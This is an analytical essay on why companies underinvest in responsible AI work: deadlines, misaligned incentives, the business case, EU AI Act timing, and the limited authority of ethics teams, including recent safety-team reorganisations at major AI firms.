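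Some of the advice also requires more data. In the published *AI Fairness Checklist*, Madaio and colleagues warn that a team that considers each group separately may miss harms to people who belong to several groups at once. A team that sorted applicants by two sexes, five ethnic groups and four age bands would have 11 separate groups but 40 combinations. A test set of 2,000 applicants would average only 50 people per combination, and some combinations may have almost none. The team would need to pay for more data or find someone who knows how far to trust results from such small samples.

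The study is good evidence of what practitioners thought was slowing them down, but weaker evidence that a checklist would help, because participants only commented on a draft and on hypothetical scenarios. The researchers left trials with working teams for later. They recruited through mailing lists, social media and personal contacts, which probably attracted people who already cared about fairness. All four researchers worked at Microsoft Research or had been interns there.

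In 2024, Madaio, Chen and colleagues returned to the subject in *Tinker, Tailor, Configure, Customize*, studying the work of adapting a fairness checklist to a particular setting. By then, according to Deng and colleagues, data scientists and product managers were customising items and fitting them into their existing tools, which few practitioners in the 2020 study had done. That is progress, but somebody has to spend time rewriting the checklist before the team can use it.

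### More than 120 studies

Time pressure persisted as companies adopted more tools. Deng and colleagues cite studies by Lancaster and others (2024) and Smith and others (2025), in which practitioners said unreasonable time limits had restricted them to surface-level checks for bias. The practitioners believed they could have done deeper analyses with more time. This is plausible, although neither they nor the researchers could observe what they would have done.

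More than 120 of the 161 papers in the review mention that companies often give responsible AI a lower priority than other AI development. The examples run from 2019 to 2025, so the problem has persisted.

But the figure counts papers, so it does not mean that three-quarters of companies neglect responsible AI. Several papers may have drawn on staff at the same large firms, while many companies appear in none. A paper with a dozen interviewees also counts as much as a survey of a thousand people. The figure does not measure how low the priority was, so a paper about a team with no time for fairness work would count the same as one about a team with less time than it wanted.

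A manager also cannot tell from the count which shortage to fix first. Deng and colleagues give the same figure, more than 120 papers, for practitioners lacking the expertise or training they needed. With 161 papers in total, at least 81 must report both problems. Some teams in those papers may have lacked skills because their companies would not pay for training, and others may have found the work slow because nobody knew how to do it.

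### A six-week launch

Suppose the team building the applicant-ranking system has six weeks until launch. A fairness check takes two weeks. If it finds a serious gap between groups, the repair takes another three, including a retest. The launch date then depends heavily on when the check begins:

| Check begins | Check takes | Repair ends | Launch |
|---|---|---|---|
| At once | 2 weeks | End of week 5 | On time |
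| After week 4 | 2 weeks | End of week 9 | 3 weeks late |
| After week 4 | 1 week | End of week 8 | 2 weeks late |
| After week 4 | No time at all | End of week 7 | 1 week late |

The first two rows involve the same check, repair and people, but different start times. A team that starts at once finishes with a week to spare, while one that waits until the end of week four finds the gap on its planned launch day. Whoever controls the date must then choose between delaying the launch by three weeks and releasing a system with a known fault.

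Waiting to start the check can still look sensible in week one, because the team can launch on time if the check finds nothing. Suppose there is a one-in-three chance that the system needs a repair, in which case starting late delays the launch by three weeks. The average delay is then one week, which a busy manager might accept. The manager may find a three-week delay much harder to accept when it happens.

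Starting early also requires something to test. Most fairness software needs a trained model's predictions, and many teams have no usable model in the first week. They could examine the training data first, or run the check on a rough early version of the model and accept that the results may change. If they can do neither, they need a later launch date from the outset. Deng and colleagues call it a failure when companies leave responsible AI work until just before deployment, or even after it, and want it built into existing reviews and model evaluations.

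### Start-ups and large firms

Start-ups find it harder than large technology companies to get support for this work, according to Deng and colleagues, who cite six papers. In one of these, from 2021, practitioners at small businesses and start-ups understood why they should assess bias or explain their models' decisions, but had little time for either because their companies were trying to survive. Large companies were more likely to have a dedicated team.

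A company's size also affects how it can use a checklist. Some start-up employees told Madaio and colleagues that they would welcome suggestions about what to ask at each stage, but they had no formal process for any part of software development. Participants from large companies already had formal processes for security, privacy and accessibility. Large companies can therefore add fairness questions to existing reviews, but a start-up has to create a review first.

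The same work also takes up a much larger share of staff time at a small company. A four-person start-up has 24 person-weeks in total during a six-week project, so a check that occupies one engineer for two weeks uses a twelfth of them. At a firm with hundreds of engineers, the share would be negligible. The three-week delay in the example is just as long for both, though, and the large firm can't necessarily shorten it by adding engineers.

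This may be why people in bigger companies also describe deadlines as a matter of survival. The engineer who spoke of competitors' weekly cadence added that the company would "die" if it spent three years developing a product. The company was apparently not a small start-up, since the engineer also said its product teams and divisions had spent years putting privacy rules into practice. A large firm can usually afford a fairness specialist but may still give that person too little time.

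### Testing time at OpenAI

OpenAI has far more money than most companies, but its staff have also complained about the time available for testing. In April 2025 the Financial Times, citing eight people familiar with the matter, reported that OpenAI had given staff and outside groups just days to assess recent models. According to Investing.com's summary, *OpenAI cuts back on AI model safety testing* (2025), testing had also become less thorough, with fewer resources. City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push* quotes one current tester as saying, "This is when we should be more cautious, not less". The Decoder's *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates AI development* identifies the new model as o3 and contrasts the few days of testing with six months for GPT-4.

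All three articles retell the same Financial Times story, so they count as one piece of evidence. The drop from months to days is striking, but elapsed time is a poor measure of thoroughness because a company that automates its tests can run more of them in a day. The claim about fewer resources and less thorough work is more worrying, and outsiders can't easily check it.

In October 2026, David Robinson, who had led transparency work on OpenAI's safety team, made a similar complaint under his own name. He resigned and wrote in The Atlantic that the company "sprints from one launch to the next" without enough care. Chen (2026), in *Former OpenAI employee says AI should be regulated like nuclear power plants*, quotes his call for "layers of redundancy and careful, time-consuming planning" before frontier models are released.

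In reply, an OpenAI spokesperson said the company was tightening security in its research and testing systems, working more with outside testers and improving live monitoring of its models (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI safety staffer quits, urges nuclear-style safeguards*). The company also said it was making sure its models did not become more capable than it could safely manage. These measures are relevant, but none guarantees testers a minimum number of weeks.

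OpenAI's better answer is that it shelved the launch of GPT-6.1 Astra that same week, after the model failed the company's own safety tests. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, which OpenAI had published in August, presents new safeguards as guiding the pace of its work. The shelved launch shows that a test result has outweighed a release date at OpenAI at least once. It does not show whether testers usually have enough time, because a test can only stop a launch over a problem that testers had time to look for.

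These were safety tests of general-purpose models, so they provide little evidence about how long a bank or a hiring company allows for a fairness check. They do suggest that money alone is unlikely to solve the problem of time.

### Making the tools quicker

One remedy for a shortage of time is to make AI ethics tools faster to use. Deng and colleagues found that many researchers recommend this. Fairness software could explain what each measure captures and when it is suitable, which would also help with the shortage of skills. Tools could also fit into the programs that teams already use, so that practitioners see warnings during ordinary work and do not have to arrange a separate meeting. Farsight, which researchers designed with ten industry practitioners in a 2024 project, helps people identify possible harms from language models while they build a prototype.

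Saving time makes an ethics tool less useful when its purpose is to get people to discuss risks. Madaio and colleagues note that checklists in aviation and medicine often serve as memory aids, while those in structural engineering are used to make sure that the right people have met and discussed the risks. They designed their own checklist to prompt discussion, and they criticise the yes-or-no questions in many others for making complicated decisions look like simple compliance. A team could answer such questions in ten minutes without raising any disagreements.

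Their participants saw the same danger. One product manager expected good results from a formal process because "people will optimize for it". Another warned that a numerical target would be "easy to game, without making things more fair". Both could be right, since a team under pressure will probably optimise for whatever lets it finish soonest. Even pilots, whose lives depend on the result, have skipped checklist items or combined several when they thought other checks covered them.

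Software can do more of the chores that teach a team very little, such as copying results into a report, finding the right form and reformatting data. I would keep these separate from decisions such as which groups to compare or how large a gap is acceptable, because the tool is supposed to make people think about those. One engineer in the 2020 study liked privacy templates that came with one or two rows already filled in. The examples showed what an answer should look like, and the engineer still had to think of the rest.

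Making a check faster can also help the schedule less than starting it earlier. In the hiring example, a team that starts the check after week four launches a week late even if the check is instant, because the repair takes three weeks and only two remain. Starting the slow, two-week check in week one would have left time for both the check and the repair.

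## Incentives for companies, managers and workers

If the team building the applicant-ranking system discovers a serious gap on the planned launch day, a manager has to decide whether to accept a three-week delay. The best choice for the company may not be the best one for that manager or for the engineer who found the gap.

### What the delay costs, and whom

Suppose delaying a system's release to repair it would cost the company $300,000 in lost sales and extra wages. If the company releases the system without the repair, it has a 5% chance of losing $10 million through lawsuits and departing customers, which is an expected loss of $500,000 (5% of $10 million). Delay therefore saves an expected $200,000, assuming the repair removes the risk.

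The product manager earns a $20,000 bonus if the system launches on time. If the $10 million loss occurs, the company will cut her pay by $50,000, but the chance of that is 5%, so her expected penalty is only $2,500. On average, releasing the faulty system earns her $17,500 and costs her employer $200,000.

She could choose this without being dishonest, because the bonus arrives this quarter, while a lawsuit may take years, and by then she may work somewhere else. A harsher penalty would be impractical, since it would have to reach $400,000 before its expected cost matched the bonus. It would be easier to change the bonus, for example by paying it in full when a failed fairness check causes the delay.

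Even without a launch bonus, an engineer who wants a promotion can have a reason to avoid fairness checks. If the company's performance reviews count finished features, two weeks spent on a check look like two weeks of low output. Everyone involved in a successful launch can also cite it at their next review, while preventing a harm is much harder to take credit for because nobody can show that the harm would have happened.

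In this version of the example, the company could solve the problem by aligning its employees' incentives with its own. Now suppose that applicants bear most of the harm. The total is still $10 million, but $8 million of it is wages that wrongly rejected applicants never earn, and the company can lose only $2 million. Its expected loss from releasing falls to $100,000, so a $300,000 delay no longer pays.

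| Who decides | Cost of delaying | Expected cost of releasing | Cheaper choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company, facing a $10 million loss | $300,000 | $500,000 | Delay |
| Manager | $20,000 | $2,500 | Release |
| Company, facing a $2 million loss | $300,000 | $100,000 | Release |

With the smaller loss, a better bonus scheme would not help, because the company and the manager both gain by releasing the system. The example also understates the likelihood of harm to applicants by setting it at 5%. A system with a known gap would probably disadvantage some applicants from its first day, whether or not anyone sued.

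### What practitioners said about their rewards

Interviews suggest that many real incentives resemble the manager's. For *Where Responsible AI meets Reality* (2021), Rakova, Yang and colleagues interviewed 26 people from 19 organisations in late 2019. All of them did some responsible AI work that directly affected products, and 21 were in the United States. The researchers found them largely through other interviewees' recommendations and left out anyone whose job was purely research. Eleven did this work as volunteers, outside their official roles.

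The researchers asked what each company's pay and performance system was meant to encourage and what it actually encouraged. Interviewees most often said their companies judged them on work that generated revenue. Those on product teams often had to describe their results in terms of clicks, new users or churn, the rate at which customers leave. One interviewee said many volunteers struggled to fit AI ethics work into their performance evaluations. Some companies also rewarded complex technical solutions whether or not anyone needed them, which put engineers at a disadvantage when the best fix was simple.

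Rakova and colleagues sorted the answers into common practice, newer practice at a few organisations, and what interviewees hoped for:

| | Most common | Newer, at a few organisations | Hoped for |
|---|---|---|---|
| When the organisation acts | After media or regulatory pressure | Reviews of systems for potential problems | Ways to anticipate risks before they arise |
| How it measures success | Revenue and product use | Measures of responsible AI risk; rewards for internal education | Responsible AI in product teams' targets; reviews that credit qualitative work |
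| Who is accountable | Often unclear | Several teams, through existing procedures | Every team involved in the product, with reports required before release |
| How people settle conflicts | Personal judgement and contacts | Formal processes, sometimes with rigid incentives | Goals for each person that follow from the organisation's mission |

Even after a company adopted a process for identifying ethical conflicts, rigid incentives could discourage people from resolving them. For example, a research team might struggle to justify a fairness project when the company's measures of success favoured other work.

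The interviewees already cared about responsible AI and may have noticed more than their colleagues did how poorly it was rewarded. The researchers recorded only 11 interviews and relied on notes for the rest. They gave few counts for particular incentives and did not examine pay records or promotion decisions. The study is good evidence that committed practitioners felt their employers rewarded the wrong things, but the interviews could not show whether the targets interviewees hoped for would change what companies release.

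### Performance targets for documentation

Some companies have since begun counting good documentation of model evaluations towards performance targets, a step towards what these practitioners wanted. Deng and colleagues cite two papers on this, from 2024 and 2025, and contrast them with earlier studies in which people who documented their work usually did so on their own initiative. Two papers are too few to show how common such targets are.

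Rakova's interviewees hoped for more than a documentation target. They wanted responsible AI among the targets of the whole product team, including the people who decide when to release. In the hiring example, the engineer could meet a documentation target by recording the gap carefully, and the manager could still collect her bonus by launching anyway. Both would get good reviews even though applicants would be assessed by a faulty system.

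The company could instead give the manager a target for the size of the gap at launch. That would affect her decision more directly, but it would also give her a reason to prefer whichever fairness measure made the gap look smallest, so someone without a launch bonus would have to choose the measure.

### Asking for less effort

People who can't change the bonus scheme have to persuade those who can, or at least get more time and money from them. Deng and colleagues identify four ways practitioners try to do this: reducing the effort involved, appealing to long-term profit and reputation, pointing to customer demand, and invoking regulation.

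*Strategies for Increasing Corporate Responsible AI Prioritization* (Wang, Datta and Dickerson, 2024) gives the most detailed account of when these appeals succeed. Between July and September 2023, the researchers interviewed 16 people from 13 companies who had seen or influenced how their companies set priorities. Ten were scientists or engineers, and four were managers or executives. The researchers asked what had worked, so the answers show what participants thought had persuaded their companies. The researchers could not check whether the companies would have acted anyway.

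Nine of the 16 participants said that companies are far more likely to adopt ethics work that is easy to do. Attaching the work to a change already under way helps. One participant's team made a responsible AI change while the company was moving to new hardware. Another participant's team prepared its measures in advance so that colleagues who asked for help would not have to wait.

This approach fails when the necessary fix takes a lot of time. One participant said the ethics team avoided acting as a gate and instead tried "to be a steering wheel". That may keep the team welcome in meetings, but it won't make room in the schedule for the three-week repair the hiring model needs. The same participant admitted that working this way meant never reaching "the radical thing that you want to reach".

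For *Learning about Responsible AI On-The-Job*, Madaio, Kapania and colleagues (2024) spoke to people who design courses on responsible AI. Many felt pressure from their employers to make the courses "lightweight". One described a Consequence Scanning exercise that anyone could do in 45 minutes to an hour. Some learners asked only to be told how to get through the company's AI review. Their teachers worried that such instructions would encourage people to complete required steps with as little effort and thought as possible.

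### Customers and reputation

Customer demand came up in 13 of Wang and colleagues' interviews, and seemed to matter most in healthcare and finance. One participant worked at a hiring company with no more than 100 employees. The company needed the trust of underserved communities, and of small firms that could not risk using biased systems, or it would have no customers. Deng and colleagues cite two studies in which work on explaining AI decisions gained support once customers asked for it. A company has a more immediate reason to do this work when a sale depends on it than when it is only promised future profit in general terms.

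The people a system harms are often not its customers. For example, employers buy applicant-ranking systems, and applicants have no say in the purchase. An employer that fears a discrimination lawsuit may demand evidence of fairness, while another may want only a faster shortlist. Madaio, Kapania and colleagues warn that companies that learn about problems from customers may favour the largest or highest-paying ones over the communities a system harms most.

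Reputation can matter even when no customer complains. Every participant in Wang and colleagues' study mentioned fear of bad press. Six said it helped to have a list of other companies' public failures ready, and one called this the most effective argument. A few used the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reported failures. Three found it persuasive to combine a number with a story about a user's experience, although many said such numbers were hard to produce.

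Fear of bad press can also lead companies to keep their work on responsible AI private. One participant's company was doing such work but would not discuss it publicly or make any visible change, in case journalists criticised the attempt. Favourable publicity was a much weaker motive. The one notable exception was an organisation that had won a public ethics award and wanted to live up to it.

Seven participants thought companies could stand out by taking responsible AI more seriously than competitors that had mistreated or dismissed their ethics teams. This may be one of the cheaper options for companies that can't afford to compete on generative AI. But another participant pointed out that companies can claim responsibility without doing much, because "no one agrees on what's enough". A customer comparing two vendors' statements may be unable to tell which vendor repaired its model.

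### The business case and its critics

Appeals to customers and reputation belong to a broader argument, usually called the business case for ethics:

1. A company will pay for work that it expects to increase its profits or reduce its losses.
2. Ethical failures cost companies money through lawsuits, fines, bad press and lost customers.
3. Preventing a failure before launch usually costs less than dealing with it afterwards.
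4. A company should therefore pay for ethics work, at least up to the point where the work costs more than it saves.

Practitioners often make this argument. Some of Rakova's interviewees told their companies that fixing problems before launch was much cheaper, and one of Wang's participants spoke of "ethical debt", time saved now that the company must spend later. The argument makes sense in the original hiring example, where a $300,000 delay prevents an expected loss of $500,000.

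The business case for responsible AI is less persuasive when money is short or the benefit is distant. Ten of Wang's 16 participants said that responsible AI comes second to a useful product and financial success. Three mentioned hiring freezes that had left people with more work, which made it easier to neglect ethics. One said, "You need revenue to pay for the people" who will solve the problem. That is true, but the company will still need revenue next quarter, so the same argument could be used to keep postponing the work.

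A more serious objection is that the business case ignores any harm that costs the company nothing. This builds on Wong and colleagues' worry that ethical aims may end up serving commercial ones. When applicants bear $8 million of the $10 million loss, the business case favours releasing the faulty system. Deng and colleagues cite studies in which companies used fairness tools mainly for public relations, or adopted ethical practices only where they suited the business. Many practitioners also told researchers that appeals to profit were more likely to produce superficial compliance than real change.

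Defenders of the business case can reply that it secures resources companies would not otherwise provide. A fairness specialist hired to avoid lawsuits can also find gaps that would never lead to one, and the data, software and training remain available for the next product. Since many teams have no such resources, refusing on principle to talk about money could leave the applicants worse off.

The business case for ethics work is a stronger argument for finding problems than for fixing them. An ethics specialist's salary is already in the budget when she discovers a gap, but each repair causes a further delay and needs separate approval. If the only accepted reason for a repair is that it saves the company money, she will find harms that she cannot get anyone to fix. A company could avoid some of this by using the business case to set the budget and deciding separately, before anyone knows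 the results, how large a gap it will tolerate.

Companies also respond to more than money. One of Wang's participants found that appealing to colleagues' morals often worked. Two others worked at companies that had used outside grants to explore fairness for longer than their own budgets would have allowed. These are three people's accounts, and a moral appeal may more easily persuade a colleague to help for an afternoon than to accept a three-week delay. Still, practitioners who talk only about profit may be leaving out an argument that some of their colleagues would accept.

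### Regulation as an incentive

Regulation can make a company pay for harms that it could otherwise ignore. In the version of the example with a possible loss of $2 million, delay becomes worthwhile if something such as a fine raises the possible loss above $6 million, or if closer inspection raises the chance of that loss from 5% to more than 15%. Neither change automatically gives the manager enough reason to delay. At 15%, her expected penalty is $7,500, still much less than her $20,000 bonus, so the company would also have to change her incentives.

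Nearly all of Wang's participants named legal compliance as a reason to prioritise responsible AI. Some companies went further than the law required. One participant in finance described following stricter rules because the law might change, and another hoped that voluntary action would help prevent tougher requirements. Deng and colleagues find that appeals to regulation work particularly well in companies with established legal and compliance departments, where legal risk already receives attention and funding.

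But five participants described real or imagined legal pressure hindering their work. One found it very unclear what the rules required. Another was unsure whether doing the work might itself create legal risk, and noted that even a weak lawsuit could expose embarrassing internal material. That possibility might persuade a company either to fix its model or to avoid measuring the gap at all. A third saw a reason not to exceed current rules, since the extra work might conflict with future ones.

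Requiring harm assessments can also produce little more than paperwork. In *I Don't Think RAI Applies to My Model* (2025), some practitioners at companies with mandatory assessments found the process bureaucratic. Three of them did the study's exercise without the vivid stories it was testing. One asked, "Okay, is this the end of it?", and all three identified only surface-level harms.

The European Union's AI Act shows how much the incentive depends on timing. The European Commission's *AI Act* page lists software that sorts CVs for recruitment as high-risk, so the applicant-ranking system would very likely fall into that category. But the EU amended the law in 2026 and postponed the rules for high-risk systems. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a research briefing updated in October 2026, the main dates are:

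| Date | Rules that apply from then |
|---|---|
| February 2025 | Bans on certain practices, including emotion recognition in workplaces |
| August 2025 | Rules for general-purpose AI models |
| August 2026 | Most other rules, with enforcement of those in force |
| December 2026 | A ban on AI systems that generate non-consensual intimate images or child sexual abuse material; a transparency duty for certain older systems that generate content |
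| December 2027 | Rules for high-risk uses such as recruitment |
| August 2028 | Rules for high-risk AI built into regulated products |

The rules due to take effect by December 2026 now apply, but those most relevant to the hiring model do not. Banks are in a similar position, because the Commission also classes credit scoring as high-risk when it can deny people loans. Clancy (2026) reports in *EU banks welcome high-risk systems breather from delay in AI act* that banks were pleased with the postponement, although since August 2026 they have had to tell customers when they use chatbots.

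The delay occurred partly because the technical standards were not ready. A company that follows an official standard is presumed to meet the corresponding legal requirements. The European standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025, and published the first of these standards, on quality management, only in October 2026. Companies therefore had a legal deadline without the detailed guidance meant to help them meet it. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, criticises the AI Act for demanding too much of high-risk systems and calls the amendments "more cosmetic than real". On this view, the amendments gave the EU more time but did not solve the underlying problem.

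Deng and colleagues find, however, that expecting regulation often leads companies to write policies, create specialist roles and set aside money before anyone enforces the rules. A company that plans to sell new versions of its ranking system after December 2027 has a good reason to start now. But a manager deciding about a launch in December 2026 can postpone that work for almost a year and still collect this quarter's bonus. For now, an engineer who wants the repair would do better to cite the discrimination and privacy laws that already apply.

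## Leadership support and the authority to stop a launch

Suppose the engineer who wants a three-week repair works for a chief executive who often talks about responsible AI. She still needs someone to move the launch date. Practitioners often say that ethics work depends on "leadership support", but the phrase covers at least four things:

- public endorsement, such as published principles or a speech to staff
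- staff and budget for an ethics team
- early access, so that the team hears about a product while its design can still change
- decision authority, held by the ethics team or by an executive who will use it on the team's behalf

A company can give an ethics team endorsement, staff, access or decision-making authority without giving it the others. One interviewee in *Minimum Viable Ethics* worked on an ethics team with its own product managers, engineers and designers. The team was not responsible for any product, so its members had to search the company for projects. Another interviewee joined a high-priority launch three months before release and summed up the instructions as "It doesn't matter what you find or what you think." That company had well-defined ethics guidelines and release procedures. It had provided endorsement, staff and some access, but left the launch decision with the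 product team.

Some ethics teams get authority only in emergencies. During elections or after bad press, companies temporarily let them change products much more freely than usual.

Leaders' endorsement may not reach the people who build the products. Ali, Christin and colleagues (2023), in *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics*, contacted ten product managers they knew at large technology companies. Only one of the six who replied had heard of a responsible AI or AI ethics team at their company. Six replies are too few to generalise from.

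### Working by persuasion

Ali and colleagues' study draws mainly on 25 interviews. The researchers first spent about 40 hours in 2022 observing talks, conferences and webinars on AI ethics, then contacted more than 150 people. Many declined because of non-disclosure agreements, advice from company lawyers or privacy concerns, so the study may lack some of the people with the most to lose by taking part. Most of those who agreed were doing or had done responsible AI work at firms with about 6,000 to several hundred thousand employees. The researchers included four people who worked in machine learning without an ethics role, to learn how colleagues saw ethics staff. One of the study's four authors worked at Google Research.

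Interviewees mostly found product teams friendly. Problems arose when a recommendation needed time or money, because few ethics workers could require anyone to act on it. One former engineer said that sometimes "no VP is willing to advocate for our team" when it gets in the way of a launch.

Ethics workers therefore relied on persuasion. One identified the most influential person on a product team and made sure that person attended when he presented his results. Another learned each team's jargon and avoided the words "fairness" and "ethics", offering instead to help make "a better product". A third worried about how often she could message engineers without annoying them. Ali and colleagues call such people "ethics entrepreneurs", because they have to win support for a new practice that the organisation has not given them the power to impose.

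Because ethics workers relied on persuasion, they spent more time with teams that welcomed them and sometimes gave up on teams that didn't. A company that works this way may therefore give the least scrutiny to the product teams that care least about ethics, which probably need it most.

Launches took priority over almost everything else. Product managers controlled time and resources, while senior leaders set release dates with investors in mind. Teams often consulted ethics staff only after they had trained a model, when major changes were hard to make. Ethics staff who wanted to slow something down also had to argue against numerical targets. An intern at a company that depended on user engagement had to look for proof that leaving its platform alone would lose the company more money than restricting it, and he did not think he ever saw such proof.

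Frequent reorganisations also made persuasion harder. The same intern had three bosses in three months and could not find out what earlier staff had tried. Someone whose influence depends on knowing the right engineers can lose much of it when those engineers change teams. A formal power to refuse a launch would be less fragile because it would pass to the next person in the post.

Some interviewees also felt at personal risk. One, who had started his company's AI ethics work, left because he expected to discover a serious problem just before a launch and have no protection if he reported it. He said that ethics workers often had to deliver such news without being senior enough to make the decision. Many interviewees thought the risk was greater for people from marginalised backgrounds. They mentioned Timnit Gebru, a Black computer scientist whose departure from Google in 2020 was widely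 reported.

One of the four interviewees who did not work on ethics was a director at a large technology company. He had never consulted its fairness team and said that because the company was well managed, "issues like that rarely surface". Academics had repeatedly criticised his company, including his part of it, for racial bias in its algorithms. He may have had good reasons for his confidence, but his answer shows how a senior person can be content with a review system that has never alerted him to a problem.

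Ali and colleagues call all this decoupling. It can be a gap between an organisation's formal policy and its practice, as when a company publishes a fairness principle but never tests for fairness. It can also be a gap between practice and the intended result, as when a company tests every model but releases the unfair ones anyway.

The interviews are good evidence of how the work feels to the people doing it, but they can't show how often product teams rejected a recommendation or whether the rejected recommendations were sound.

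### Owners without a clear place

Three years before those observations, Metcalf, Moss and boyd (2019), in *Owning Ethics*, studied people in similar jobs and called them "ethics owners", after the corporate term for the person responsible for making sure a project happens across the company. They did fieldwork and interviewed 17 people from companies with more than 1,000 employees and a headquarters or large office in California. Two of the interviewees were outspoken workers with no supervisory role. The others led teams or had some responsibility for ethics in their jobs.

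Many of these ethics owners were unsure where in the hierarchy their work belonged. Some companies debated whether the ethics owner should report to an executive focused on internal work, such as the chief technical officer, or to one who deals more with outsiders, such as the chief lawyer. The choice affects what the ethics owner hears about. A chief technical officer is likely to learn of a new model early, while a chief lawyer may learn of it later but have more power to object.

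The two studies differ more on remedies. Ali and colleagues' interviewees wanted leaders to require early reviews and to let ethics staff insist on changes before launch. Metcalf and colleagues doubt that procedures would be enough, because the people running them share the industry's assumptions that talented engineers can judge ethical questions for themselves, that technology can solve social problems, and that the market decides what a company can afford to do.

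They compare the danger to the Challenger space shuttle disaster. In Diane Vaughan's account, NASA engineers and managers followed their risk procedures responsibly but gradually came to accept signs of danger as normal. Ethics reviewers could do the same if each product is only slightly worse than the last one they approved. This is another reason to set the acceptable gap in advance. It is a weaker reason to do without reviews, because engineers would then have no set limit at all.

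### How a review becomes compulsory

*Minimum Viable Ethics* examines ethics work in product decisions more closely than either of those studies. Its researchers interviewed 26 people in the United States between February and July 2023. Twenty-one did ethics work full-time, and the rest were contractors or volunteers. They came from eight companies, five that sold mainly to businesses and three social media companies. Three of the eight had between 300 and 3,000 employees, and the other five had at least 80,000.

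Compulsory reviews had usually begun as optional ones. Ethics staff went from team to team asking people to take part, which one described as "banging on virtual doors". During these early reviews, ethics staff worked out what to ask and product teams got used to answering. Later, with support from senior leaders, companies made the review a condition of release, alongside their privacy, security and accessibility reviews.

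In the more developed versions of the review process, lawyers and policy staff marked some products as high-risk. The product team supplied an impact assessment and test results, and designated reviewers approved the release in stages. Some senior leaders read these documents closely enough to question whether a team had chosen its most flattering data. Reviewers required essential changes before release and scheduled slower ones for later versions. Product teams knew the review was coming, so they had to think about possible harms beforehand.

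Reviews failed to change products at several points. Some product teams kept their release dates secret, which made it hard to plan repairs that would take months. One ethics team could not get a version of the product that matched what customers would use, so it wrote its own software to collect the product's outputs. In another case, an ethics team wanted to restrict sensitive inputs and outputs in a feature of a generative AI product. The product team considered the feature exciting and easy to sell, and kept it as it was but accepted stricter limits in other parts of the system.

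Ethics staff had much more control over measuring problems than over fixing them. One team added a fairness measure to the platform its company used for testing product changes, but an interviewee said that "having people take action on it is another" matter. Many interviewees did not know how product teams reached their final decisions. This limits the study, because those interviewees can't say how much their advice affected the decisions.

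Lawyers seemed to have the most power to override a product team. One interviewee, who worked on AI ethics as a contractor or volunteer, said that if a single lawyer calls something a legal requirement, this "will override any amount of executive disgruntlement". The researchers deliberately did not recruit legal or policy staff, so this description of lawyers' power comes entirely from people in other roles.

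In the study, ethics work succeeded mainly when it also met a legal requirement, improved the product for many users or dealt with a public crisis. A product manager who worked on fairness said there was "virtually no way" to get a fix approved if it would significantly harm the product and the problem posed no legal risk. Fixes for problems that affected small groups were also hard to justify, because they hardly changed the company's main figures.

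### Team closures and reorganisations since 2023

An ethics team can also lose its staff, or its place in the company, at short notice. Several people interviewed for *Minimum Viable Ethics* lost their jobs before or after their interviews. In the best-known early case, the newsletter Platformer reported in March 2023 that Microsoft had laid off its entire ethics and society team as part of 10,000 job cuts. The team, which helped product designers apply the company's AI principles, had about 30 members at its largest in 2020 and about seven after a reorganisation in October 2022. Microsoft kept its Office of Responsible AI, which sets rules for the whole company, and said it had increased the number of people working on responsible AI there and in its product teams.

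In November 2023, The Information reported that Meta had broken up its Responsible AI team and moved most of its members to generative AI. Meta said this would bring them closer to the development of its main products. In May 2024, OpenAI dissolved its Superalignment team, which studied how to control AI systems more capable than people, and said it was integrating the work across its research. OpenAI had promised the team a fifth of the computing power the company had secured by mid-2023, but Fortune later reported that the team never received that much.

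Meta made another cut in October 2025, this time in the organisation that reviews its products for privacy and regulatory risks. The company said this was because automated checks had replaced some of the manual reviews.

OpenAI reorganised again in 2026. In July, *OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits* (Stan, 2026) reported that the company was merging safety and research under a new vice-president as its head of safety, Johannes Heidecke, left. In August, the Financial Times reported that at the end of July OpenAI had disbanded its Preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks from its models. *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026) repeated the report and said the company had described the change as streamlining before it sold shares to the public. Constantin later added OpenAI's response, "We have not disbanded the Preparedness team".

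The two sides disagree less than that denial suggests. Both say senior staff in existing teams are taking charge of separate risks, such as biological and cyber risks. Constantin thought that no single team now had an overall view of the risks. OpenAI replied that the research leaders all report to Saachi Jain, its head of safety. Nobody appears to have lost a job. Whether the arrangement is weaker depends partly on whether Jain sees the combined results in time to act on them, and outsiders can't easily find that out.

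DIGITIMES's *Google moves AI safety team into global affairs in DeepMind overhaul* (2026) reports that Google planned to move about 90 AI responsibility staff out of DeepMind, its AI laboratory, in early September as part of a wider reorganisation. They would report to the global affairs organisation, closer to the company's lobbying and public policy work. Some people inside Google feared that the team would lose independence and become worse at finding risks in new models. *Google shakeup sparks fears over AI safety*, by the whistleblower campaign group Blueprint for Free Speech, also mentions fears about access.

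The fear that the team would lose access is easier to assess than the fear that it would lose independence, because access depends on whether the team still sees new models as early as it did before. Outside DeepMind, the team would no longer answer to the people who build the models, which could make it more independent of them, but it would also work alongside colleagues whose job is to defend Google's interests to governments.

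None of these changes proves that a company's ethics work became less effective. A team may have had little influence before it closed, and its former members may have more in product teams. But even a reorganisation without job losses can break the working relationships that Ali and colleagues' interviewees depended on. To judge the lasting effect, an outsider would need to know whether the people who took over the work have the same budget and early access, and whether any of them can stop a launch.

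### Who can refuse, and who can overrule

Companies organise ethics work in several ways, and many combine them. The table describes typical versions of four arrangements. The ways of bypassing these arrangements are partly inferred from the interviews.

| Arrangement | Who can refuse a launch | Who can overrule | How a product team might avoid it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advisory team | Nobody on the team | The product manager can simply ignore the advice | Consult it late, or not at all |
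| Specialists placed in product teams | Usually nobody except the product manager | The product manager, who may also be the specialist's boss | Leave the specialist out of important meetings |
| Review board | The board, for cases that reach it | Usually a senior executive | Describe the product so that it does not count as high-risk |
| Binding launch gate | A named reviewer, for every product covered | Only a named executive or the company's directors | Call the release a pilot or a minor update |

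An ethics specialist inside the product team has the best chance of hearing about a problem early. Microsoft and Meta both stressed the role of their product teams when they closed central ethics teams. But a specialist whose boss wants to launch on time may find it harder to object than an outsider. One applied scientist in *Minimum Viable Ethics* worked closely with several product teams in turn, and each gave the ethics staff a different level of access, resources and priority.

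A review board depends on someone sending it the right cases. A few of the people Ali and colleagues interviewed worked at companies where an impact assessment at the start of development identified "sensitive uses", which then needed a committee's approval. These interviewees mostly liked the process, partly because it caught problems that less experienced colleagues had missed. The applicant-ranking system should reach such a committee, but it might not if the product manager describes it as a tool for sorting documents.

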